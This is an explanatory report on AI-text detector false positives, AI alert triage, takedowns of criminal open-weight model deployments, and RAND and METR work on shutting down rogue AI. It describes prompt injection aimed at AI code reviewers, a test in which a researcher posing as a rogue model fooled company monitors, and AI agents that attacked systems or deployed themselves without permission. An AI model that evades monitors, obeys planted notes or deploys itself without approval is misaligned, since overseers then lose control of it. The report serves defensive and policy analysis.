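An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of people overall but 10% of those who write in a second language. If 2% of that group's texts are machine-written, only 16% of the alarms about them will be right, compared with about 65% for people in general.

The best-known evidence of such a difference comes from Liang and colleagues' *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), reprinted as a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). They ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written and almost none of the American ones, according to Mount Royal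 University's *Advisory* (2026).

The likely cause was limited vocabulary, which makes text more predictable. False alarms fell sharply when Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays, and rose when they had it simplify the American essays. Perversely, students could avoid being accused of using AI by having it reword their essays.

The study also shows that detectors share errors. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, at an average rate of 61.3%, all seven would have flagged the same three or so at most.

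Those detectors are now obsolete, but a larger study found similar problems in other freely available ones. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 academic documents by non-native English speakers, each in its original form and after professional editing. On documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Binoculars flagged almost nothing, while four simple predictability tests flagged nearly everything, which suggests that the tests' standard thresholds don't suit academic writing.

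Park and colleagues found that editing the same documents made one detector less likely to wrongly flag them as AI-written and another more likely. MAGE's false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. Paying an editor may therefore make a student more or less likely to be accused, depending on which detector the university uses. But the study had no comparison group of native speakers and didn't test the leading commercial detectors, and one of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents.

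Autistic writers may also face more false alarms. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. After they cut the posts to equal length, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is small, and it is weak evidence about current products because the detector was OpenAI's from 2019. Chambers and Kelley also inferred who was autistic from the forum each person posted in, and some recent posts may have been written by AI.

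### What the detector makers reply

According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin responded to Liang and colleagues by reporting that its false positive rate differed significantly for non-native speakers only on texts below its 300-word minimum. The company includes writing by second-language learners in its training data, tests each new version on more than 700,000 papers from before ChatGPT, and aims to flag fewer than 1% of human-written documents.

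Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives Turnitin's own reported false positive rate as 0.51% and Pangram's as 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, on academic essays. At those rates, 100,000 human-written papers would produce about 500 false alarms with Turnitin and 4 with Pangram. If Pangram's rate held for the platform in the first example and the detector caught 90% of the scams, it would just meet the 95% target even when only 0.1% of texts were scams. But the rate may well not hold there, because scam messages and the posts around them are much shorter and more varied than academic essays.

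The audits by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI also favour the newer products. In Epoch AI's tests, Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms. Originality.ai's false alarm rate was 4% overall, but it was 10% for fiction and only 1% for blog posts and scientific writing, so a literary magazine that relied on the average would underestimate how many false alarms to expect.

*AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, mentions a study in which 160 genuine student assignments produced no false positives. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2%. HEPI concludes that no single accuracy figure applies everywhere, and that false alarms are most common for people who learned English later.

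The newer detectors may have largely solved the problem that Liang and colleagues found. Epoch AI notes that Pangram doesn't use perplexity, the measure that disadvantaged the TOEFL writers, although GPTZero does. But Epoch AI took its human texts from well-known bloggers, published fiction writers and scientists, so its results don't show how often the same products flag a first-year student writing in a second language.

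### What a false accusation costs

Most documented cases come from universities. In November 2024 a professor at Adelphi University in New York accused Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student, of using AI to write an essay. Turnitin had given the essay a score of 100%. That score is the share of sentences that the software classifies as AI-written, not the probability that the student cheated.

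Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that had classified the essay as human-written. The university still found Newby responsible and required the student to attend a plagiarism workshop. The penalty was mild, but the family hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

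In January 2026, 14 months after the accusation, a judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). The judge ruled this way because the professor had later written an email that undermined the accusation, and because the university had ignored the other two detectors' results, denied Newby an adviser, and had the same official issue the decision and handle the appeal.

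Marber decided that the university had no valid basis for its finding against Newby and had broken its own rules, but made no general judgement about the reliability of detectors. CBS News went further than the ruling and reported that the court had found that Newby didn't use AI. The two detector results in Newby's favour weren't strong evidence of that, since a detector that misses a lot of AI text will clear many people who used it. But they showed that the detectors disagreed, which the university should have considered.

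Another student, at the University of Houston-Downtown, won an appeal in October 2026 against an F for allegedly submitting AI-generated work (Wallace, 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*). A University of Michigan student who sued over a similar accusation cannot do so anonymously, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). Students who go to court to clear their names may therefore have to make the accusation public. Staff can face accusations too. In Times Higher Education's *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?*, a lecturer who regularly reported students for suspected cheating describes facing the same charge over a paper submitted to a journal.

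These cases don't show how often accusations are wrong, because the people who win are the most likely to attract attention. Some universities' records are more informative. According to Mount Royal University, Washington State University's review board dismissed 33% of its AI cases between 2023 and 2025 because a detector's result was the only evidence. Some of those students may well have used AI, but Washington State couldn't prove it. The university cancelled its Turnitin AI detection in February 2026.

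Accusations are easier to uphold when they rest on evidence that anyone can check. A Dubai court confirmed a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis, pointing to its fabricated references, as Ali reported in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme*. A tribunal can check whether a cited work exists. Bassett and colleagues point out that inventing references is misconduct whether or not AI did it, so the university doesn't need to determine who wrote the text.

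#### Legitimate users of open-weight models

People who run open-weight models for honest purposes could face similar harm, although far fewer cases are documented. Some of the 69 honest services wrongly flagged in the earlier example might be small companies hosting the model they advertise. They would lose customers if a marketplace removed them because of the alarm.

Searches for misused models are likely to produce even more false alarms, because the targets are rarer. SentinelLABS found standard instructions for removing safeguards on only 201 of 175,108 exposed servers. A test that caught 90% of those 201 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 180 correctly and 1,750 wrongly. The wrongly flagged servers might belong to hobbyists, students and a clinic with a badly configured firewall, and even correctly flagged ones might belong to security researchers.

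Detectors can also correctly flag AI-assisted text that breaks no rule. Bassett and colleagues give the example of neurodivergent students who understand the material but have difficulty expressing it in writing, and who use AI much as others use a spell checker or a screen reader. Someone might run an AI model locally for this purpose to protect their privacy. It would be a mistake to treat the model's involvement as proof of wrongdoing.

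### Using AI to sort the alarms

Even harmless false alarms take time to review. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the teams that monitor company networks receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and leave 67% of them unreviewed. In some workplaces, up to 99% of alerts are false.

Conventional software can block a blacklisted address but can't judge an ambiguous case. Security companies are therefore adding language models to do *triage*, which means reading an alert, gathering related records, and either closing the case or passing it to a person with an explanation.

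Suppose a team receives 4,484 alerts a day, of which 1% are real attacks, and its analysts can review a third of them. If they choose at random, they will find about 15 of the 45 attacks. If a model first closes half of the alerts, including 5% of the real attacks, the analysts can review two-thirds of what remains and will find about 28. The model closes about two real attacks a day, but the team still finds nearly twice as many as before.

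Early results are promising, but independent evaluations in real workplaces are still scarce. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite one controlled test in which analysts with AI help finished investigations 45% to 61% faster than those working by hand, and were more accurate. In a simulated exercise, a system trained on two years of incident data halved the alerts that needed human review and cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes.

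A model that triages alerts may close too many if it is rewarded for reducing their number. It may also give a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its decision, which makes its mistakes harder for analysts to spot. Checking a sample of closed alerts helps, but the sample has to be large to reveal rare mistakes.

The model's most distinctive weakness is that it has to read material written by the suspect. An attacker can include text meant to influence the model, a form of indirect prompt injection, which also threatens agents. In March 2026, Cloudflare found programs on its own platform containing notes that told AI reviewers the code was harmless. Cloudflare (2026) then added similar notes to 100 programs known to be malicious or abusive and had seven models judge them. The notes led some models to clear programs they would otherwise have flagged, but made others more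 suspicious.

Some of the models were also more suspicious of notes in certain languages. The test can't show whether this leads to false accusations, since every program in it was malicious. But this difference is a reason to check whether a reviewing model treats honest programmers differently when they write comments in those languages.

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads a program, and comparing any claims of safety with what the program does. Both measures work better for code than for a phishing email, where the suspect's words are the evidence. A reviewing model that reads the same text as the detector isn't an independent test, because the same features may mislead both.

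Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore favour increasing a system's independence gradually. In the simulated exercise, analysts at first checked everything the system produced and approved every critical action. They let it handle routine cases alone only after it had proved reliable. A model might likewise sort alerts long before anyone lets it suspend an account.

### What an appeal needs

The accused person first needs to see the evidence. Unlike a plagiarism report, which identifies a source that both sides can read, an AI score comes with nothing that anyone can check. Turnitin doesn't show its AI report to students, though an instructor can download and share it. For a meaningful appeal, the person should at least receive the flagged text, the score and what it measures, the threshold, and the detector's name and version. The version matters because companies update their products without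 notice. Turnitin changed its English-language model in October 2026, so rechecking an old essay may give a different result.

Full disclosure is harder when the suspect may be a criminal, because details of a fingerprinting test could help an operator evade the next one. A platform could instead show an independent examiner the questions and reference data in confidence. It could give the operator the results and a chance to offer an innocent explanation.

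The accuser should also have to prove the case. Bassett and colleagues warn that students often have to prove their innocence, which may be impossible. Drafts and editing histories can help, but agents can now fake a convincing history, and many honest people don't keep drafts. It is also unfair to penalise someone for lacking records nobody told them to keep.

Many universities require proof that misconduct is more likely than not. Bassett and colleagues argue that detector scores can never meet this standard, even when combined with other signs such as a change in style. Their own error rates contradict this, because they imply that an alarm is more likely right than wrong once about 1.1% of papers are AI-written. But that calculation is for an average paper, and the accused may belong to a group that the detector flags much more often. Bassett and colleagues are therefore right that a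 detector's score is not enough when it is the only evidence, and Turnitin agrees that its score should not be the sole basis for action.

A person with the authority to reject the alarm should make the decision. That person also has to examine other evidence, because someone who has seen a high score may see signs of AI everywhere. Bassett and colleagues describe staff who treat lists, semicolons or words such as "delve" as confirmation, although models learned these from human writing. A reviewer could reduce this bias by reading the text before seeing the score, or by asking the student to discuss the work.

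Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal. LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*, a law firm's note on the Newby case, draws this lesson for schools in general. It applies equally to platforms, where the same team or model might otherwise review its own decision.

Whoever relies on a test should publish its error rates at the threshold they use, for the relevant kinds of text and groups of people. A rate for academic essays doesn't help someone accused over a product review, and an overall average doesn't help a second-language writer. Jabarian and Imas propose regular public audits of detectors, similar to regulators' stress tests of banks. Platforms could also publish how many alarms they acted on and how many of those decisions they later reversed. A low reversal rate would be reassuring only if people knew how to appeal and could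 afford to. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* goes further and recommends that universities stop using AI detection as primary evidence.

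## Stopping a deployment once it is found

Once an identification has survived review, someone has to decide what to do about the deployment. The possible responses range from an email to the server's owner to releasing an AI that hunts the target. None of them can delete every copy of an open-weight model, so they work by taking away something that one deployment needs, such as a server, a web address, a payment account or a stolen password. The times in the table are rough estimates:

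| Response | Who may do it | Time it takes | What the operator needs to resume | If the identification was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the operator, host or model repository | Anyone | Days, if anybody answers | Often nothing | Someone answers an unnecessary question |
| Suspend accounts or hosting | The company that provides them | Minutes to days | A new account, or a machine at home | An honest business goes offline until it appeals |
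| Share indicators with other defenders | Anyone who holds the data lawfully | Minutes to hours | New addresses and domains | Many defenders repeat one mistake |
| Block traffic | Each network's owner | Seconds | A new address | Other users of the same address lose access |
| Seize servers or domains | Police, or a company with a court order | Weeks to months | New servers, domains and customers | Innocent customers lose service without warning |
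| Interfere with the agent through a decoy | The decoy's owner | As soon as the agent takes the bait | A fresh start for the agent | A harmless agent wastes time or fails |
| Release AI that hunts the agent | At most a government | Unknown | Unknown | Uninvolved people's computers suffer damage |

How much a takedown achieves depends on how fast the operator recovers. If a deployment runs for *T* days before someone stops it, and the operator needs *R* days to restart it, it is running for this share of the time:

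*T* / (*T* + *R*)

A scam service that lasts 30 days before each takedown and needs one day to restart operates 97% of the time. Defenders could cut that to 50% by finding every new version within a day, or by taking away something that takes 30 days to replace. Loading a downloaded model onto another rented machine may take an hour. Customers, payment channels and stolen passwords take much longer to replace, so they are better targets.

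### Notices, suspensions and blocks

A notice works best when the operator is careless or is also a victim, as the owners of many exposed Ollama servers seem to be. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looks for exposed language models, hijacks them and uses them to mine cryptocurrency. Most owners of a hijacked server would presumably want to close it. A criminal would treat the same notice as a warning to move, so investigators planning a seizure usually keep quiet.

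Hosts and repositories have the power to act on a notice. OpenRouter, for example, stopped listing the suspect Maverick service soon after Parikh's audit. A repository can act just as fast, but anyone with a copy of a deleted model can upload it again under another name.

Hosting companies can suspend a customer under their terms of service without going to court. The fastest procedures are the ones companies have built to stop their own agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the system OpenAI introduced after its agents attacked Hugging Face. An AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must then pause the agents unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

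A rule that stops the agent in cases of doubt makes sense when the company applying it bears the harm from mistaken stops and can restart the agent. If a cloud company applied the rule to its customers' servers, the customers would bear that harm.

Smaller interruptions do less harm if the defender is mistaken. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. A defender who is only fairly sure could start by halting the session. Such a product can stop a hijacked approved agent, but it can stop an attacker's own agent only if that agent depends on credentials the defender controls.

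Whoever finds an attack can also share *indicators of compromise*, details such as web addresses and file signatures that help others recognise it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, through which AI developers, cloud companies and others around the world would pool signs of attacking agents and coordinate action against them. They also want a standard format for alerts, so that companies can use each other's warnings. The exchange would receive less information about models run on private hardware, since no provider would have logs to contribute, but victims could still report the activity they saw.

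Indicators lose value quickly when an agent can change its address and rewrite its tools during an attack. A signature of the model file has a similar weakness, because any fine-tuning changes the file. Sharing indicators also spreads errors. If 50 companies block an address because of one mistaken report, their blocks may look like 50 independent reports, and the owner has to persuade each company to reverse its decision.

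Blocking traffic has a great advantage over the other responses because the defender doesn't need to know who the operator is or where the model runs. A hospital can refuse connections from an attacking agent even if the agent runs in a basement on another continent. But the attacker may need only minutes to get a new address, and blocking an address can also cut off many innocent people who share it, such as customers of the same cloud company or mobile network.

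### The EvilTokens takedown

In September 2026 Microsoft and its partners shut down EvilTokens, a criminal service that used an open-weight model. *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* (Kapko, 2026) reports that about 1,000 criminals used the service, and that investigators linked it to more than 12,000 compromised email inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. The victims included estate agents, banks and health-care providers, according to *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026).

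The service exploited a login method meant for devices such as printers and smart TVs. The criminal started a login and emailed the victim a code to enter. Entering it gave the criminal access to the victim's account without a password, and this access could last even after the victim changed the password. AI tools then searched the inbox for upcoming payments and suggested whom to impersonate.

Some of those tools ran on Llama. Cisco Talos' *artoken inside an eviltokens affiliate panel targeting microsoft 365* mentions Llama models hosted by Groq, a company that runs open-weight models for its customers. According to Abnormal AI's *EvilTokens*, Llama extracted account numbers, wire amounts and payment deadlines from the emails, while an OpenAI service translated them.

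The takedown was slow. EvilTokens opened in February, and the security company Sekoia published an analysis of it in March. Microsoft told London's Metropolitan Police about the suspected administrators in August. On 15 September, acting on a US federal court order, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites. They also disabled more than 175 other domains by Kapko's count, or 150 according to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). Three days later the police arrested two men, who are on bail while the investigation continues.

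None of this affected Llama, which the operators could load onto another computer the same day. They would find it harder to replace the websites and win back customers, who had paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had traced about $1.1 million of these payments, so returning customers would risk exposure. Microsoft and its partners also notified potential victims, which matters because seizing a website doesn't cancel access that criminals have already stolen.

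EvilTokens was an easier target than a private deployment would be. It had to advertise, take payments and keep its websites reachable, and its Llama models ran on the computers of a company that could close the account. The case is good evidence that defenders can break up a business that uses an open-weight model, but little evidence that they can stop a single fraudster running one on a laptop. Steven Masada of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit warned that the business "model it demonstrated will not disappear with it".

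Court seizures are now routine for Microsoft. According to Greig, the EvilTokens disruption was the unit's 40th authorised by a court and its first against what the company calls an "end-to-end AI-enabled cybercrime service". Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* that in October a US court let the company seize and redirect domains belonging to three more phishing platforms, which had enabled over 750 million messages since January. Redirecting a domain sends its visitors to a server that the defender controls, which stops the scam and can also reveal which computers were contacting the domain.

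Taking control of domains can also disrupt legitimate services. In June 2014 a federal court in Nevada gave Microsoft control of domains belonging to No-IP, a company that provides fixed web names for home servers, cameras and similar devices. Criminals were using some of the names to control malware. Microsoft meant to block only those names, but a technical error on its side cut off harmless users too, millions of them according to No-IP. Microsoft returned the domains within days and later acknowledged that No-IP had not knowingly taken part in the crimes.

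No-IP had no chance to object beforehand, because courts often hear such requests without the other side present, to avoid warning criminals. When Microsoft announced the takedown of EvilTokens, its court filings were still sealed. So an innocent host may learn of the case only when its service stops.

### The legal limit on striking back

Microsoft needed a judge because American law gives companies wide freedom to act on their own systems but very little on anyone else's. A company may block a visitor, record what an intruder does, and delete a rogue agent from its own server. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids entering another person's computer without authorisation and has no general exception for victims who retaliate. The offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act also depends on whether access was authorised, so good intentions are not a defence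 there either.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies use "defensive measures" on their own systems and, with written consent, on those of others. It excluded any measure that would destroy or substantially harm someone else's system, or give the company unauthorised access to it. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have let victims enter an attacker's computer for limited purposes, but neither passed.

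The usual objection to *hacking back* is that the victim may hit the wrong target. Attackers often work through computers they have hijacked, so the machine the victim strikes may belong to a clinic. The objection is especially strong for open-weight models, because a fingerprint doesn't show who is running one.

Governments can go further than companies if a court approves, and the FBI has disabled or removed malware on private computers several times. In 2011 it took over the control servers of Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and used a substitute server to send the malware a command to stop running. In 2021, under a warrant, it deleted backdoors that hackers had left on hundreds of American email servers, without first asking the owners. It did not install security updates or look for other malware. By January 2025 it had removed PlugX, spying software that it attributed to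 hackers working for China, from about 4,200 American computers. It sent the malware a built-in command to delete itself, after testing that the command did not affect legitimate files.

Since a 2016 change in court rules, one US judge has been able to authorise remote access to damaged computers in five or more judicial districts, so the FBI doesn't need a separate warrant in each. The warrant gives it no authority in other countries, where it needs the cooperation of local police.

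These precedents would cover some rogue deployments better than others. If an agent had copied itself onto a stranger's server, the copy would resemble malware, and a judge could plausibly order its removal. Rapid7's scan of exposed Ollama servers suggests a harder case. Outsiders may have loaded models onto many of these servers, but the owners may have installed the same models for their own use. A tool that automatically found and deleted the model file would then delete the owner's copy too. Language models also have legitimate uses, and an agent built on one may have no off command that an outsider can send, whereas PlugX had no legitimate use and always responded to the same command.

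Decoys, or honeypots, let defenders disrupt an agent from within their own systems. Mittelsteadt and colleagues list active disruption as a benefit of honeypots for agents. A decoy can occupy an agent with worthless tasks, give it false information, or show it text that makes it abandon its goal. The time and tokens an agent spends on a decoy cost its operator money. Wasting an agent's time is probably more reliable than planting instructions, because the models that attacked Pasquini and colleagues' decoy usually recognised such instructions as manipulation.

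Using a decoy against an unapproved agent is usually lawful as long as the effects stay on the defender's machine. Tricking the agent into damaging its operator's computer would be unlawful, just as breaking into that computer directly would be. Mistakes should be fairly harmless, because legitimate agents have little reason to enter a decoy, though a security tester's agent might.

### RAND's digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

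In the most extreme option, the defender's AI would enter other people's computers to fight the target there. Vermeer (2025) examines this as a last resort in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND. Vermeer assumes that a rogue AI is spreading around the world and is likely to cause an imminent catastrophe, and considers only measures that could work globally and that the United States could take alone at short notice.

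The two alternatives to AI tools are drastic. One is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings might protect much of the hardware, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. The other alternative is to shut down the internet, which would be hard because it has few central points of failure. Even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without removing it, and people would have to coordinate the clean-up without the internet.

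Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more likely to work, while calling them highly speculative. The paper describes two designs.

*Digital vermin*, an idea that Vermeer credits to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto the computers the rogue AI uses and compete with it for processing power. They would not need to find or understand the AI. Like the malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines, they would keep the processors busy, but with useless calculations. Vermeer lists two requirements and one desirable feature:

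- The vermin need advanced hacking abilities, to get into new systems and stay there.
- They have to modify themselves well enough to survive in unfamiliar systems and hold out against the rogue AI's attempts to remove them.
- Ideally, they would have a kill switch, so that people could remove them after the crisis.

*Hunter/killer AI* would instead look for the rogue AI on each infected system and delete it. It would need the same hacking abilities, and it would have to disrupt, contain or remove an opponent that adapts. It would also have to remain under human control or share human aims.

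Vermeer considers the hacking requirement practical, arguing that a world with such a rogue AI would already have the necessary technology. That technology might not be enough because, as Vermeer notes, the rogue AI may have secured the computers it controls against vermin. If it had fixed the vulnerability it used to get in, defenders would need to find another one.

A kill switch could stop the vermin if they went on consuming the world's computing power after the rogue AI had gone, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Vermeer therefore treats the switch as optional, since stopping the AI may matter more than recovering afterwards. That choice is defensible if the alternative is extinction, but it rules out using vermin against any lesser threat.

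Vermeer suspects that a hunter/killer AI may not be able to be both strong enough to beat a rogue AI and controllable. The hunter may need to be as independent as its opponent, choosing targets, changing its methods and acting faster than people could approve each step. Every restriction that keeps it under control also gives the rogue AI something to exploit, but a hunter free enough to win may leave people with two AI systems they can't control. A second AI could supervise the hunter, though this might slow it down too much.

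Vermeer also suggests that the dilemma may be less severe because a rogue AI would probably have to steal its computing power, a little at a time, from scattered and defended machines, while the hunter could have whole data centres. If an AI's abilities depend mainly on its computing power, a restricted hunter with far more of it might still beat an unrestricted opponent.

Whether that advantage would matter depends on where the hunter has to run. A data centre could help it find weaknesses, plan, and run thousands of attempts in parallel. But the hunter has to delete the rogue AI on the infected machines, many of which are small, and it may have no more computing power there than the rogue AI does. It could direct the work from the data centre over the internet, but an internet shutdown would then cut it off. Vermeer's suggested order avoids this problem by using the AI tools first, then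 shutting down the internet to stop whatever survives from spreading again. The hunter would also lose its advantage if the rogue AI had taken over a data centre of its own.

Vermeer describes both designs as *tool AI*, meaning narrow systems with no ability, or only a restricted ability, to act for themselves. That category is hard to apply to a system that breaks into computers, copies itself and rewrites its own code to survive, and calling such a system a tool doesn't establish whether anyone could stop it.

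### The worm that removed another worm

A much simpler program has already tried something similar. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. About a week later another worm, Welchia, also known as Nachi, began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw, and restarted the computer. Then it looked for more computers to enter.

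Each copy of Welchia searched for other computers by sending a stream of short test messages to see which addresses would answer. With many copies doing this at once, the traffic clogged whole networks. Welchia disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. In September it got into the State Department's computers, and the department's system for checking visa applicants went down for several hours.

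Welchia had versions of several features that Vermeer lists. It could get into new systems and remove its target, and its author had set it to delete itself in 2004. The harm came from thousands of copies acting at once on networks whose owners had not agreed to it and could not prepare. It did not come from a loss of control in Vermeer's sense, because Welchia did what its author had programmed it to do.

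An AI could pace itself better than Welchia did, and it could check what a computer was for before restarting it. But digital vermin would overload computers on purpose, which Welchia did only as a side effect. A hunter/killer AI would also find its target harder to identify. Welchia could recognise Blaster by its file name because Blaster always looked the same, but a hunter pursuing an altered open-weight model would have to tell it apart from harmless copies. Any error in its test would be repeated on every machine it reached.

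### Whether a shutdown would succeed

Defenders would need such weapons only if ordinary shutdowns failed. METR has studied this question inside AI companies, where defenders have the greatest advantage. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI's own agents could start a *rogue deployment*, which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they monitored those models.

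METR's *Progress Report* (May 2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small unapproved deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or made one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents were good at engineering and much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting an opponent's moves.

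Finding a deployment depends on monitoring, which has failed in tests. A METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from the inside, playing the part of a rogue model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and planning, as they would a model's written reasoning. In another test that Axios describes, Anthropic's monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 every time.

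The companies also had some influence over what METR published. They could withdraw without explanation and remove private information, and METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither well supported nor important to the conclusion. METR says these limits don't change its findings. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months. OpenAI's agents began gathering on the German wiki five days after the report came out. This is compatible with METR's conclusion, since agents can go unnoticed for weeks when nobody is investigating and still be easy to stop once somebody investigates.

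METR has been more doubtful about stopping rogue agents outside a company, in particular about whether authorities could shut down hidden clusters of computers running them. A company owns its machines, keeps the logs and can cut the power, whereas machines outside it belong to many owners in many countries, and an agent built on open weights can resume from any surviving copy. So a finding that OpenAI could shut down its own agents doesn't show that anyone could shut down a population of Qwen agents on rented and stolen servers.

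Government planners seem to share this doubt. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many thought current capabilities would be inadequate and an effective response might be nearly impossible. The scenario specified that the agents were already widespread, so the exercise is evidence about one bad case, not about how likely that case is.

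The participants also favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Retaliating against China for an agent that nobody controlled would be a far worse mistake than suspending the wrong account.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, suggested building advanced AI chips that work only with a valid licence, so that whoever issued the licences could switch off a hidden computer's chips without finding them. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against determined attackers, and countries with access to such chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them. The licences would not affect chips already in use or small models that run on an ordinary laptop.

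Vermeer puts more hope in planning. The paper considers only what one country could do alone and immediately, and finds no option likely to be reliable. If governments and companies had agreed on their roles before a crisis, they could take many local steps at the same time, such as isolating an infected network or cutting the power to a particular data centre. Each step would do less damage than a global weapon, and the people taking it would have authority over the machines involved.

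## Keeping defences ahead of open-weight models

Defenders can also limit the harm from unapproved AI systems by fixing the weaknesses that those systems would exploit. This requires no detector and leads to no false accusations. In Unit 42's case, the attacker's agent would have found no vulnerable n8n servers if every owner had updated the software, regardless of which model the agent ran on. But defenders have to fix the weaknesses before models that anyone can download become able to exploit them.

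### The head start

The best closed models are better at hacking than the best open-weight ones. If a developer gives defenders early access to a new closed model, the defenders can use it to find and fix flaws in important software while attackers who rely on downloaded models still have weaker ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap as "a preparation time".

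In July 2026, AISI estimated this gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. It gave open and closed models the same tests and looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well as each open one. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

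Other estimates are similar. Earlier in 2026, Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined many hacking benchmarks into one index and put GLM-5.3's lag at 6-7 months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then compared a Chinese model whose weights came out in November with an Anthropic model from June, and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

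Open-weight models are closer behind in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December.

The gap between release dates is only a rough guide to defenders' head start. Defenders gain time if a developer shares a model with them before releasing it, or if the developer uses the model to look for flaws. They may have less time than estimated if open-weight models are better at finding flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, because the tests mostly measure whole attacks.

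### How much a few months can achieve

A simple model, which is an illustration and not a forecast, shows why the length of the lag matters. Suppose that a closed AI system finds a flaw and the software's maker releases a fix at once. Each owner who hasn't yet installed the fix is equally likely to do so on any given day. When open-weight models catch up, the share of systems still unpatched is

exp(−*L* / *t*)

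where *L* is the lag and *t* is the average time that owners take to install the fix.

| Average patching time | Still exposed after a 6-month lag | Still exposed after a 3-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2% | 5% |
| 3 months | 14% | 37% |
| 6 months | 37% | 61% |
| 24 months | 78% | 88% |

The number of systems exposed depends only on the ratio of the lag *L* to the patching time *t*, so halving *L* has the same effect as doubling *t*. Defenders have little control over how fast open-weight models improve, but they can patch faster.

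In practice, the fix is rarely available immediately. By custom, someone who reports a critical flaw gives the software's maker up to 90 days to release a fix before making the flaw public, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. If preparing the fix takes up two months of the lag, the figures for a three-month patching time rise from 14% to 26% and from 37% to 72%.

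Some owners never install the fix. If 10% never do, a six-month lag leaves 22% of systems exposed even when the fix is immediate, and even a longer lag can't bring the figure below 10%. Most attacks already target known flaws that companies haven't patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Companies often have to test an update to make sure it won't crash their systems, and many updates require downtime.

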